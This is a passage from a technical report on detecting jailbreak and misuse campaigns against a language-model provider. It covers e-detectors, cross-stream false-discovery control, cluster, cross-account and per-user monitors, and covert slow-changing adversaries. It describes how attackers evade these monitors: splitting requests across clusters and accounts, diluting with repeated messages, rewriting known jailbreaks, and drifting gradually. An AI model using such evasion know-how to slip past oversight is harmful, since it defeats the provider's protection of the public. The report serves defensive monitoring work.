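A rule with a high ARL can still raise many early false alarms, because a few very large values can pull up an average. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a rule that flips a coin and raises a false alarm on either day 1 or day 7. Its ARL is four days, but half of its false alarms come on the first day. Similarly, a rule that alarms on day 1 or day 6,999 with equal probability has an ARL of 3,500 days. If the provider ran it on 500 streams, it would get about 250 false alarms on the first day.

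Nobody would build that rule, but some useful rules also concentrate their false alarms at the start. Ramdas describes a chart with an ARL of 100 observations that uses a low limit for the first observation and a higher one afterwards. It has a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first observation, but a 39% chance of immediately detecting a one-standard-deviation change that is present from the start, compared with at most 9% for rules that spread their false alarms more evenly. Its worst-case delay is slightly longer, at 11.5 observations instead of 10.8. Restarting a CUSUM at half its threshold also detects early changes faster but raises more early false alarms. If the provider used a chart like Ramdas's to restart all 500 streams after a guardrail update, it would expect 50 false alarms that day.

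The problem can make the ARL meaningless. In *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026), Ramdas constructs a case in which each observation records one flip of each of infinitely many coins. Before the change, one unknown coin always lands heads. After the change, all the coins are fair. No test on a fixed amount of data can reliably detect this change, because any of the infinitely many coins could be the rigged one.

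A rule can still meet any ARL target and have an average delay of at most two observations. It randomly picks either a fair coin or one rigged to almost never land tails, flips that coin at each observation, and alarms on the first tails. With the fair coin, it soon raises a false alarm. With the rigged coin, it waits so long that these rare runs account for nearly all of the ARL. If the chance of picking the rigged coin is 1%, the chance of a false alarm on the first observation is 49.5%, whether the ARL is 100 or a million.

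Ramdas's remedy is to keep the ARL requirement and also require that the chance of a false alarm by time m be at most m/A for every m. With A = 3,500, the chance of a false alarm on the first day would be at most 1 in 3,500.

### How an e-detector works

An e-detector is a running statistic that satisfies both conditions without an exact model of normal traffic. It starts from a bet against the baseline. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a gambler who doubts a forecast and pays one dollar for a ticket on the next observation. The payout, called an e-value, is never negative and averages at most one dollar if the forecast is right. A payout of $20 or more is evidence against the forecast, because it would occur at most one time in 20 if the forecast were right. The gambler can build up evidence over time by reinvesting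 the money each day.

For a monitor, the forecast is the baseline. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, handle the unknown start of the change by giving the gambler a new dollar every day:

1. Each morning, the gambler opens a new account with that day's dollar. The account is a bet that the change begins that day.
2. When the day's data arrive, every balance grows or shrinks by the same factor L. In normal traffic, L must average at most 1, whatever happened on earlier days.
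3. The monitor adds up the balances. The total M follows the update M = L × (previous M + 1), so there is no need to store each account.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches a threshold A.

In normal traffic, the gambler's bets make no profit on average, even if the gambler decides when to quit by looking at the balances. The gambler receives one dollar a day, so the average total at a false alarm is at most the average number of days until then. The total is at least A at any alarm, so the average time to a false alarm must be at least A days.

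The bound for a fixed period has a similar proof. The gambler now quits at the alarm or on day m, whichever comes first, and so has received at most m dollars. Since an alarm leaves the gambler with at least A dollars, A × P(alarm by day m) is at most m.

Both arguments need only the condition on the average of L, so they don't require a Poisson distribution, constant variance or independence between days. If L is a likelihood ratio, M is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, but a likelihood ratio is guaranteed to meet the condition only if the provider has the right baseline distribution. Other choices of L require the provider to know much less about the baseline.

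### An e-detector for a daily score

Shin and colleagues give a factor that works for any score X between 0 and 1, provided that its average on a normal day, given the days before, is at most m:

L = 1 + λ × (X/m − 1)

Here λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. L is never negative, and if the average of X is at most m, the average of L is at most 1.

The provider can turn its daily flag count into such a score by treating counts below 340 as 340 and counts above 460 as 460, subtracting 340 and dividing by 120. A count of 400 gives a score of 0.5, so m is 0.5. With λ = 0.9, the factor simplifies to

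L = 1 + 0.015 × (count − 400)

The factor ranges from 0.1 to 1.9. In the 14 days of counts used to compare the classical rules, the first day's 392 flags give L = 0.88 and M = 0.88. The second day's 417 flags give L = 1.255, so M = 1.255 × (0.88 + 1) = 2.4. M is 3.8 on day 4, just before the campaign starts, and rises to 38 on day 10 and 147 on day 14.

This is much slower than Shiryaev–Roberts with the correct Poisson model. A campaign of 20 extra flags multiplies M by about 1.26 a day. At that rate, M would pass 930 around day 22 and 3,500 around day 28. Shiryaev–Roberts passed 930 on day 13, so relying on less information about the traffic delays detection by about nine days at that threshold.

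In return, the e-detector's false alarm guarantee can hold even when the statistical model is wrong. If heavy users double the standard deviation of the flag count to 40, a CUSUM with the Poisson threshold of 100 flags gives a false alarm about every four weeks instead of every 930 days. The e-detector's guarantee still holds if the capped score averages at most 0.5. It would detect campaigns more slowly, but it would not flood analysts with alarms.

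The best λ depends on the size of the campaign. The provider can run several e-detectors with different values of λ and average them, since an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. Taking their maximum instead would generally invalidate the false alarm guarantee.

Shin and colleagues tested this approach on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose scoring margins varied too much for a simple model. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin before the change was at most −1. A mixture of 190 bets, with an ARL of at least 1,000 games, detected an improvement in March 2015, during LeBron James's first season back with the team. With the same threshold, a CUSUM-style version, which keeps only the largest account for each bet, did not detect it until February 2016.

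They also simulated a shift in the success rate of yes-or-no data from 50% to 60%, with a target ARL of 500. A CUSUM that knew the new rate and had an exact threshold had the shortest worst-case average delay, at 91 observations, compared with 124 for a generalised likelihood ratio rule. The e-detector was competitive without knowing the new rate or using simulations to set its threshold, and it usually had the fewest false alarms before the change. These tests used a shift in one known direction, so they support the method for a provider looking for rises.

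### When the baseline is unknown

The detector above needs a limit on the normal average. Saha and Ramdas (2026) remove that requirement in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*. "Non-partitioned" means the user does not sort distributions into normal and changed ones beforehand. Their rule tests whether any single distribution could explain all the data so far.

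For a daily score, the method runs a separate set of bets against each possible constant average. These bets gain if the score moves away from that average in either direction. The method starts new bets each day and adds up the balances for each average as before. It alarms when the smallest of these totals reaches A, because the bets have then made large gains against every possible constant average.

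If nothing has changed, one of the candidates is the true average, and the smallest total can be no larger than the total for that candidate. The guarantees therefore carry over:

P(alarm by time m) ≤ m/A

With A = 3,500, the chance of a false alarm in one stream within 30 days is at most 30/3,500 = 0.86%. The known-limit e-detector satisfies the same bound.

The method needs a stretch of normal data before the change. A campaign that is already running on the first day and continues steadily looks like a slightly higher baseline. Saha and Ramdas prove that the detection delay approaches the usual logarithmic form if the change comes late enough, so a provider would do better to start the monitor well before needing it. The method also detects decreases.

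### The price of never raising a false alarm

A provider might prefer to keep the chance of ever having a false alarm small. It can do this by limiting the gambler's daily payments to a total of at most one dollar over all time. An alarm threshold of 1/α then keeps that chance below α.

The payments must then shrink over time, so a late campaign starts from a much smaller bet. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, suggest paying 1/(j(j + 1)) dollars on day j. A campaign that begins after a year therefore starts from a bet of about 1/134,000 of a dollar, and making up for that takes about 24 extra days at half a unit of evidence a day.

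Capping the chance of ever raising a false alarm increases detection delay even more when the baseline is unknown. A lasting change eventually looks like normal data from a new distribution, and the rule must have a large chance of never alarming on such data. Saha and Ramdas explain that the rule therefore has some chance of missing the change forever, which makes its average delay infinite. This cap suits a monitor that runs once for a short time, such as during the first weeks after a model's release. A long ARL with a limit on early alarms is better for a monitor that runs for years.

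### What the guarantees still assume

An e-detector doesn't require an exact traffic model, but it does require the right normal average. Suppose the provider's true normal level is 410 flags instead of 400. M then grows by about 10% a day without any campaign and would probably pass 3,500 within three months. Setting the limit at 410 would prevent this. But if the true level was 400, a campaign of 20 extra flags would make M grow by only 10% a day, compared with 26% under a limit of 400.

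The average must also be right for each day given the days before it, so the provider has to adjust for weekdays, traffic growth and guardrail updates before calculating the score. If a high count one day raises the next day's expected count, the limit has to allow for that too.

Removing the known limit requires other assumptions. Saha and Ramdas's main results assume that the days before the change are independent and have the same distribution, although they also give a version for one simple kind of dependence, a two-state Markov chain. A product launch or weekly cycle violates the assumption of a constant distribution. The rule may then correctly detect a change in traffic, but analysts would still spend six hours on an alarm unrelated to misuse.

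A provider monitoring several streams may decide when to act on one after looking at the others. Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore require the bets to remain fair given the history of all streams. A bet could be fair to someone who saw only fraud-related flags but profitable to someone who had also seen yesterday's hacking-related ones.

### False discoveries across streams

When several streams alarm together, the provider may care most about how many have changed. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average share of reported streams that have not changed, counting the share as zero when there are no reports. An FDR of 20% would allow an average of two false reports in a list of ten.

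This guarantee conflicts with the ARL. Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that if no stream ever changes, a monitor with a finite ARL will still eventually raise an alarm. Everything it reports then is false, so the FDR at the first alarm is 100%. An ARL of 10,000 days delays that alarm but doesn't lower the FDR.

They compromise by letting the permitted FDR grow with the time spent monitoring. The FDR must be at most α times the average number of days before the provider acts. If the provider will act within H days and wants an FDR of at most q, it sets α = q/H. It can then choose any day within that period to act, even after looking at the data.

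The procedure, called e-d-BH, adapts a standard method for multiple tests by Benjamini and Hochberg. It keeps one e-detector for each of the K streams and sorts their totals from largest to smallest. It then finds the largest number r for which the r-th total is at least

K / (α × r)

and reports those r streams. With 500 streams, a 90-day period and an FDR target of 20%, α is 0.2/90. A single stream needs a total of 225,000 to appear in a report on its own. If ten streams rise together, each needs only 22,500. At half a unit of evidence a day, these thresholds take about 8.3 and 3.7 days longer to reach than 3,500.

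The falling threshold would help more with a jailbreak that people use for many topics, since several streams would rise at once, than with a campaign confined to one topic. In simulations with 100 streams, e-d-BH found more of the real changes, and found them sooner, than a CUSUM method with the same kind of guarantee. Methods that assumed a probability distribution for when changes begin did well when the assumption was true.

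A simpler procedure uses the threshold K/β for every stream and limits the average number of false reports to β per day of monitoring. With K = 500 streams and a threshold of 3,500, β is 1/7. A report made after a week would then contain at most one falsely flagged stream on average, which matches the analysts' budget of one false alarm a week.

Another approach controls the FDR on each fixed date by dividing each total by the number of days since monitoring began, so the threshold rises over time. For an FDR of 20%, a lone stream would need a total of 25,000 on day 10 and more than 900,000 after a year. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* warns that FDR methods with rising thresholds can be slow to detect late changes. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) develops FDR methods based on e-values for changing sets of streams, which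 would suit a provider that adds streams for new topics and retires old ones.

An FDR target is most useful when the provider acts automatically on every reported stream, for example by tightening a guardrail. The hours the provider's analysts work depend on the number of false alarms, which an FDR target does not limit. If a list contains 40 real campaigns, an FDR of 20% would permit about ten false reports.

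### Alert fatigue

One false alarm a week may be too many even if the provider has time to investigate each one. If the provider detects one real campaign a month, about four in five of its alarms will be false. According to Axelsson, most industrial operators have lost trust in a warning device by the time half its alarms are false. This evidence is only an indirect guide to security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's security alerts, because they work differently from industrial operators. But an analyst who expects an alarm to be false also has reason to close it quickly, and could easily dismiss a campaign that looks like ordinary traffic.

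To reduce the share of alarms that are false to half, the provider would have to limit false alarms to one a month, which means an ARL of 15,000 days per stream. This adds about 2.9 days to the delay for the one-standard-deviation campaign, a small increase worth accepting if it keeps the analysts' attention. If real campaigns came only once a year, the same target would require an ARL of 182,500 days and add about eight days.

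An ARL of 500 years is hard to take literally, though. With a threshold that high, chance variation would cause almost none of the false alarms. Most would come from errors in the baseline, and raising the threshold does little to prevent false alarms if the error is lasting. Once the threshold is fairly high, the provider would save more analyst time by correcting the baseline and grouping alarms that share a cause than by raising the threshold further.

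### Different budgets for different harms

An equal ARL for every stream treats a missed spam campaign as being as serious as a missed weapons campaign. A better division follows from the logarithmic delay formula. Let r be how often campaigns occur in a stream, c the harm from each day of an undetected campaign, and D the evidence gained per day. The expected harm from delay is then approximately

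r × c × log(ARL) / D

For a fixed total number of false alarms, the sum of these terms is smallest when each stream's share of the false alarms is proportional to r × c / D. Streams with frequent, harmful or hard-to-detect campaigns therefore get a shorter ARL.

Suppose that 10 of the 500 streams cover weapons, and that an undetected campaign in one of them does 100 times as much harm per day as a campaign in any of the other 490. Campaigns are equally frequent and equally easy to detect in all streams. The provider keeps its budget of one false alarm a week.

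| Streams | Equal budget: ARL | Harm-based budget: ARL | Change in delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 covering weapons | 3,500 days | 104 days | 7.0 days shorter |
| 490 others | 3,500 days | 10,430 days | 2.2 days longer |

The weapons streams would produce about two-thirds of the false alarms, but the analysts' total workload would stay the same. The estimates of harm do not have to be precise, because doubling or halving a stream's share of the false alarms changes its delay by only 1.4 days in this example.

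The rule assumes that harm grows steadily with each day of delay. For some weapons misuse, a single answer could do most of the damage, so even a faster alarm would come too late. For those streams, the provider should also have someone promptly review every flagged conversation, whatever the alarm threshold.

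## Splitting the traffic by attack method, topic and account

A small campaign is hard to find in the total number of flags because most flags are unrelated to it. Twenty extra flags a day raise a daily total of 400 by only one standard deviation. If the provider sorts its flagged conversations by content into 100 clusters that each normally get 4 flags a day, the standard deviation of each cluster's count is 2. If all 20 extra flags fall in one cluster, its count is ten standard deviations above normal.

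In that cluster, the campaign supplies about 23 units of evidence a day, compared with 0.49 in the total. To keep the same number of false alarms overall, each of the 100 clusters needs an ARL 100 times as long, which takes only another log(100) = 4.6 units, or a fifth of a day's evidence. If the provider raises an alarm whenever a cluster gets 16 or more flags in a day, it can expect a false alarm about every 2,000 days. It also has a 97% chance of detecting the campaign on its first day, whereas CUSUM on the total took about ten days.

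Counts in real clusters will vary more than this. In the earlier example of overdispersion, an average of more than one heavy user a day set off 30 flags, and each of them alone would exceed the limit of 16. Counting each account at most once a day therefore matters even more for small clusters than for the total.

### Choosing the split

A split helps only if it puts most of a campaign in one place, and different campaigns need different splits.

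| Split by | Campaign it concentrates | Campaign it scatters |
|---|---|---|
| Attack method | A shared jailbreak that people use for many requests | An operator who tries many methods |
| Topic | An operator who wants one kind of help | A shared jailbreak that people use for many requests |
| Account | One very active user | An operation spread over many accounts |

The next table shows the effect of dividing a campaign of 20 flags a day evenly among several clusters. The delays use the rough formula log(ARL) / D, with one false alarm every 930 days across all the clusters.

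| Where the flags fall | Extra flags a day in each | Standard deviations | Evidence a day in each | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cluster | 20 | 10 | 23 | 1 day |
| 5 clusters | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 7 days |
| 10 clusters | 2 | 1 | 0.43 | 26 days |
| 20 clusters | 1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 99 days |
| Total, without splitting | 20 | 1 | 0.49 | 14 days |

Once the campaign covers more than about seven clusters, monitoring the total works better than monitoring each cluster. The formula somewhat overestimates the delay for divided campaigns, because the first of several clusters to raise an alarm will usually do so sooner than an average one. Even so, a provider should monitor the total and a few broad topics alongside the clusters, since a dozen extra streams would add almost nothing to the delay.

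Recombining the right clusters would recover much of the loss. Five affected clusters normally get 20 flags a day between them, with a standard deviation of 4.5, so the campaign would raise their total 4.5 standard deviations above normal. But it is hard to know which five to add up. In Khilar's tests on pooled chat logs, one detector's success rate fell from 100% to zero as a distillation campaign's share of the accounts fell from 20% to 0.5%. The true group of accounts would still have scored above the threshold at every size, but the detector no longer picked out the right accounts.

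Clusters also make the baseline harder to estimate. A new jailbreak may form a new cluster with no history, so even a few flags would be unusual for it. But new clusters also form for harmless reasons, so the provider has to learn how often they normally appear and how fast they grow. Existing clusters can gain or lose conversations when the software moves their boundaries, even if users' behavior hasn't changed. It is safer to keep the boundaries fixed for weeks at a time and recount past traffic whenever they move.

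A provider that searches each week's traffic for the most suspicious group will always find one, so it can't judge that group as if it had chosen the group in advance. Khilar therefore runs the same search on whole past weeks and compares the new result with those results. Shuffling past users at random would give too low a threshold, because it would destroy the groups that ordinary users form. Thresholds set once on early weeks gave false alarms in 12% of later weeks, against an intended 1%. Recalibrating the best detectors on whole past weeks gave a rate of about 2% in 17 weeks that Khilar held out for a final test.

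### Attack methods that match nothing known

A split by attack method raises the question of what to do with a method nobody has seen before. Qian and colleagues propose a monitor called Persist-3, which asks whether any one known method could explain the latest attack prompts, so a switch between known methods should not set it off. It works as follows:

1. Before the model answers a prompt, the monitor reads the model's internal representation of it and reduces this to at most 32 numbers.
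2. For each known method, it measures how far the prompt lies from the centre of that method's past prompts, allowing for how widely they spread in each direction.
3. It turns each distance into a conformal p-value, which compares the prompt with n held-out prompts from the same method. If m of them lie at least as far from the centre, then p = (1 + m) / (1 + n).
4. For each method, it averages −log p over the last ten prompts.
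5. It takes the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the method that fits best. If that number is above a threshold for three prompts in a row, it raises an alarm.

For example, if 4 of 99 held-out prompts lie at least as far out as the new one, p is 5/100 and −log p is 3.0. For prompts that come from the method, −log p averages about 1. The threshold in the main test was 2.556, so an alarm required the geometric mean of the p-values to be below about 0.08 even for the best-fitting method.

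Taking the minimum keeps the monitor from raising an alarm when attackers use a known method. Their prompts fit that method well and all the others badly, so a test that reacted to any bad fit would raise alarms constantly. Requiring three crossings in a row removes many chance alarms, which lets the researchers set a lower threshold.

They compared Persist-3 with a cumulative rival, SR-DKW. At each prompt, SR-DKW takes the largest p-value over the known methods, after adding a margin for the limited number of held-out prompts. It feeds the result into a recursion like the Shiryaev–Roberts rule:

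R = (1 + previous R) × (1 + λ(1 − 2p))

R grows when p is small and shrinks when p is large. Persist-3 uses only the last 12 prompts, whereas R can include evidence from the whole history.

The tests used eleven attack methods and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each of 330 configurations, the researchers held back one method to serve as the unknown. Each test stream had 1,000 attack prompts and switched methods halfway through. The researchers set the thresholds using only known methods, allowing false alarms in at most 1% of streams that used one method and at most 5% of streams that switched between two.

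| | Persist-3 | SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown methods detected | 45.8% | 64.8% |
| False alarms, one known method | 0 of 1,835 streams | 0 of 1,835 streams |
| False alarms, switch between known methods | 0.6% | 0.3% |

SR-DKW was better on both detection and false alarms. Much of its advantage comes from accumulating evidence over many prompts, since limiting it to the last ten cut its detection rate to 37.7%. But chance evidence also accumulates. In a follow-up test with fixed thresholds, SR-DKW's false alarm rate rose from zero in streams of 40 prompts to 14.8% in streams of 1,000, while Persist-3's reached only 1.0%. A provider using SR-DKW would have to calibrate it on streams as long as those it plans to monitor.

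Both detectors missed many new methods. Persist-3 mostly missed methods that resemble a known one. Its statistic is the evidence against the closest known method, so one good match keeps it low, however different the prompts are from the other methods. Qian and colleagues measured how far each held-out method's average evidence against its closest match lay above the threshold. Across the eleven methods, that margin correlated at 0.98 with the detection rate. A longer window helps when the margin is small but positive. If an unknown method produces the same p-values as a known one, no detector that uses those p-values can tell them apart.

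A miss of this kind is harmless if the guardrail blocks the new method as reliably as the old one. But a small rewrite might get past the guardrail and still be too similar to the old method for Persist-3 to detect it as new, so a provider would also need an independent count of harmful answers.

### What an alarm about a new method would be worth

Qian and colleagues also estimated how many successful attacks an alarm could stop. They replayed recorded attacks on one model, Llama-2-7B-chat. After the first alarm in a stream, they escalated every later prompt in that stream, for example to a stricter review. The streams contained 1,729 prompts that had originally jailbroken the model.

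| Guardrail | Blocked alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gain of 7 to 10 percentage points came from escalating another 8% to 16% of the prompts in those streams. The monitors stopped five to eight successful attacks for every 100 extra escalations. The replay assumed that escalation always prevents the harm and that attackers do not react to it. Any extra trigger can only increase the number of blocked attacks, so the fairest comparison is with a simpler one. The researchers tried a trigger that averaged the guardrail's risk score over ten prompts, and it stopped no additional attacks. But they had calibrated it differently, so it remains unclear whether a simpler trigger could work.

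The biggest obstacle to using Persist-3 in production is that its streams contained only attack prompts, so someone must first separate the attacks from normal traffic. The provider in the example has 400 flagged conversations a day, of which about 393 are harmless. Most of those would probably fit no known attack method, so the monitor could raise alarms constantly. Under favourable assumptions, the second check described earlier leaves 5.6 real flags and 3.9 false ones a day, so about four prompts in every window of ten would still be harmless.

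The order of the prompts is also a problem. The test streams used one method at a time in long stretches, but a provider's attack prompts come from many unconnected people, so known methods will be mixed. A window that mixes two known methods may fit neither of them. Persist-3 raised a false alarm in 61% of streams when the researchers switched between known methods every five prompts, and in 2.7% when they switched every 40. The provider could reduce the mixing by running Persist-3 separately on each account or cluster, although few accounts would supply ten attack prompts. For now, Persist-3 is better suited to describing a group of prompts that another monitor has already flagged as suspicious.

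### Groups of similar conversations across accounts

The online monitor of Brown and colleagues looks for such groups as requests arrive. Re-clustering all past conversations for each new request would be far too slow, so the monitor keeps only a summary of each cluster and updates it as it goes:

1. An ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation, gives the new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
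2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster. The conversation joins the most similar cluster, or starts a new one if nothing is similar enough.
3. Each cluster keeps a store of its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates.
4. A language model reviews the request if its own score is high, or if the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a threshold. The reviewer reads the request together with the most suspicious related conversations from other accounts, and then allows or refuses it.

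Pooling the scores lets several moderately suspicious conversations trigger a review that none of them would trigger alone. Few requests reach the reviewer, so the added delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

The researchers tested the monitor on simulated hacking campaigns, each spread over several accounts. They hid these among harmless records of coding and web-browsing agents, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

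| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 times | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At a looser setting with 100 times as much harmless traffic, the cross-account monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns and refused 4.30% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many. Time to detection, measured by the harmful steps an attacker completes first, was 25.4 steps with the cross-account monitor and 37.2 with the ordinary one. At the setting used for that comparison, the ordinary monitor caught only 68.3% of campaigns, and the measure counted each missed campaign at its full length.

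The table does not clearly show the shrinking advantage that Brown and colleagues report. The gap is about 11 points at the larger volume and 6 to 12 points at the smaller one, and the false positive rates differ. The table does show that campaigns are harder for both monitors to catch at the larger volume. One likely reason is that a busier cluster collects more harmless but suspicious-looking conversations, which draw the reviewer's attention away from the campaign.

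Attacks would make up a much smaller share of a provider's traffic than of the traffic in either test. With 100 times as much harmless traffic as attack traffic, about one conversation in 100 is part of an attack, compared with one in 100,000 in the running example. Refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations there would mean nearly 11,800 refusals a day. The provider could run the monitor only on flagged conversations, but it would then miss campaigns whose individual requests look innocent, which the monitor is meant to catch. A better compromise might be to keep the clustering, let the reviewer report groups without refusing anything, and send only the growing groups to people.

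Growth matters because the monitor compares a cluster's pooled score with a fixed threshold rather than with that cluster's normal level. Professional security testers might keep one cluster above the threshold every day. A CUSUM on the same cluster's count would include their steady activity in its baseline and signal only when the count rose. The two methods work well together because clustering can define the streams and change detection can then test each one for a rise.

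The researchers also had six people attack the monitor for two months with full access to its scores and cluster assignments. The attackers found that they could delay review by getting related requests assigned to several neighbouring clusters. They also found that ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster's store too long and cause false positives. The final version therefore checks each request against a set of related clusters. It also removes duplicates and sends the reviewer only the most suspicious entries.

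In the same exercise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because attackers kept reusing variants of the same prompt, even after changing accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but a longer history within one conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand tokens. These results support counting near-copies across accounts, as long as attackers keep reusing their prompts.

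### Accounts that move together

Grouping conversations by meaning can fail if a campaign's accounts also send many ordinary requests. Khilar groups accounts instead. The monitor summarises what each account asked about in a week and compares that summary with the previous month's traffic. One version then checks only whether several accounts deviate in the same direction, regardless of how unusual each account is.

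That version was much better at detecting a campaign mixed with ordinary prompts. When half of each account's prompts were ordinary, it caught the campaign in 50% to 57% of the final test weeks, while the other two versions caught it in none. With each week's full population of 260 to 469 accounts, it caught the campaign in 96% of weeks.

A provider still has to investigate after a monitor like this raises an alarm. In one set of tests, 94% to 100% of the accounts in a flagged group belonged to the campaign, but the group contained only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. A provider that already knew 30% of the campaign's accounts, such as from payment records, could find nearly all the others by looking for similar deviations. That result is a best case because it used thresholds chosen with knowledge of the test data and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size.

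These monitors detect coordination, whatever its purpose. When Khilar simulated a harmless team running a public maths test from three or ten accounts, one detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. Companies that test a model's safety would be an even harder case for a jailbreak monitor, because their prompts are jailbreak attempts. The provider could register known testers and count them separately.

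### One user over time

Following individual users is simpler than finding groups, and it works if each attacker keeps one account. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on misuse that a user spreads over many innocent-looking questions. Its benchmark consists of biology and cybersecurity questions that weak models fail to answer and well-guarded models usually refuse.

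Detectors that read one prompt at a time did poorly. Llama Guard 3, a standard safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 on the divided requests. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. Training Llama Guard 3 on examples of the same attacks raised its AUC to 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.76 on divided requests.

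The researchers kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model judge them as a set. If the model read only the latest prompts, a user who sent enough harmless ones would push the harmful ones out of view. Judging the suspicious prompts together raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller, specially trained one.

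It also resisted dilution better. In the following results, the researchers set the detectors to catch 90% of misuse.

| Harmful share of prompts | Precision, one prompt at a time | Precision, user's most suspicious prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

The first method seems to count prompts and the second to count users, so part of the difference comes from the change of unit. More than four in five of the flagged users were still harmless. That share would be too high for automatic bans, but it could be acceptable for a daily count of suspicious users if the number of harmless users flagged stayed steady.

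Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose instead keeping a record of the attack components each user has obtained. Experts first list the components an attacker would need for each kind of harm. After each session, a language model identifies which of those components the assistant's answers supplied, and the system adds them to the user's record. It flags the user once the record contains enough components of one attack. Repeated sessions don't change the record, and harmless ones shouldn't either.

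On 336 test cases, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, while Magnet caught 75.0%. A third detector, which gave a language model the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions, caught 72.0% but was easier to mislead. Repeating the messages from one session 25 times reduced its detection rate from 59% to 43%, and Magnet's from 73% to 66%.

The test cases covered only two kinds of harm, and a large share of them were attacks, so they do not show how many false flags Magnet would raise in real traffic. Magnet can only recognise attacks that experts have already broken into components. Its records also never shrink, so a harmless user with varied interests could collect many components over several years. An expiry date would limit this, but Magnet would then miss attackers who work very slowly.

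Per-user monitoring is weakest against an operator with many accounts. In the running example, 1,000 accounts share 20 extra flags a day. Over 30 days, 88% of them would get at most one flag from the campaign. About 23 accounts would get three or more, but they would be hard to distinguish from ordinary heavy users. Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker keeps one user ID, and they leave the use of several accounts to future work. Brown and colleagues (2025) argue that changing accounts still takes money and effort, especially if the provider verifies identities or payments, and that frequent changes may look suspicious. These obstacles would deter a casual user of a shared jailbreak more than a well-funded operation.

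The most useful output of a per-user monitor for a change detector is the number of newly flagged users each day. Ten newly flagged users with similar records in one week could be the start of a campaign, even if the evidence against each one was too weak to justify a ban.

### The privacy cost of linking users

Every method that pools evidence has to store some information about what people said. A per-user monitor stores each person's most suspicious prompts, most of which are innocent. A cross-account monitor shows one person's conversations to a reviewer who is judging somebody else's. Payment details, device fingerprints and IP addresses would help link an attacker's accounts, but they would also link the accounts of a person who has good reason to keep two parts of their life separate.

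Anthropic addressed part of this problem with an early system, described in *Clio* (2024), that used AI to find broad patterns in how people use its models. It covered millions of conversations without human reviewers having to read them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from such a system's summaries, describes the system's layers of protection. A language model writes a short description of each conversation and is told to leave out personal details. The system groups similar descriptions and removes groups with few conversations or few users, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. Another model then grades each group's summary from 1 to 5 for privacy.

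These protections conflict with early detection. If all 8 daily misuse conversations in the running example used the same jailbreak, they would take about a week to reach a minimum of 50 conversations. A campaign of 20 conversations a day would reach it on the third day. A minimum number of users could permanently hide a single operator with a few accounts. Clio's design suits a weekly survey of new kinds of misuse better than a daily alarm. Its published description contains no measured detection rates for coordinated abuse, as the 2025 benchmark study notes.

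More recent monitors give up some of this protection for speed and detail. The online monitor of Brown and colleagues passes conversation excerpts and session identifiers to its reviewing model, because its assessment depends on whether the evidence comes from one session or several. Khilar warns that combining all users' queries in one statistic can also open side channels, through which an outsider might learn about other users' queries from the system's behaviour. For instance, if a monitor refuses a request because of what other users have recently asked, the refusal reveals something about those users.

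A provider can limit the intrusion by linking accounts only when the counts justify it. Daily totals by topic and method require no names, and neither does Persist-3, which uses only a few numbers for each prompt. The provider could run its alarms on this data and store account identifiers separately. After an alarm, analysts would get access to the accounts in the affected cluster for a limited time, and the provider would record who looked at what. This would slow the response slightly and miss campaigns that only show up when accounts are linked from the start. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for most topics. A provider has a stronger case for permanent linking on the few topics where one success could do enormous harm, with short retention periods and human review before it restricts anyone's account.

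## Adversaries who change slowly

An operator who spreads a campaign over many accounts can also spread it over time. The operator might add a small, steady excess to otherwise normal traffic. A good monitor can limit how many extra flags such a campaign produces, on average, before an alarm. The operator might instead raise the traffic so gradually that the provider's baseline rises with it. In that case, no such limit holds unless the provider restricts how far the baseline can move.

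### When a small excess becomes undetectable

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an attacker who knows the permitted ARL, γ, and chooses the size of the attack accordingly. They compare the delay of the best possible CUSUM with γ. If the delay grows in proportion to γ, the attacker is covert, because the monitor takes about as long to detect the campaign as to raise a false alarm.

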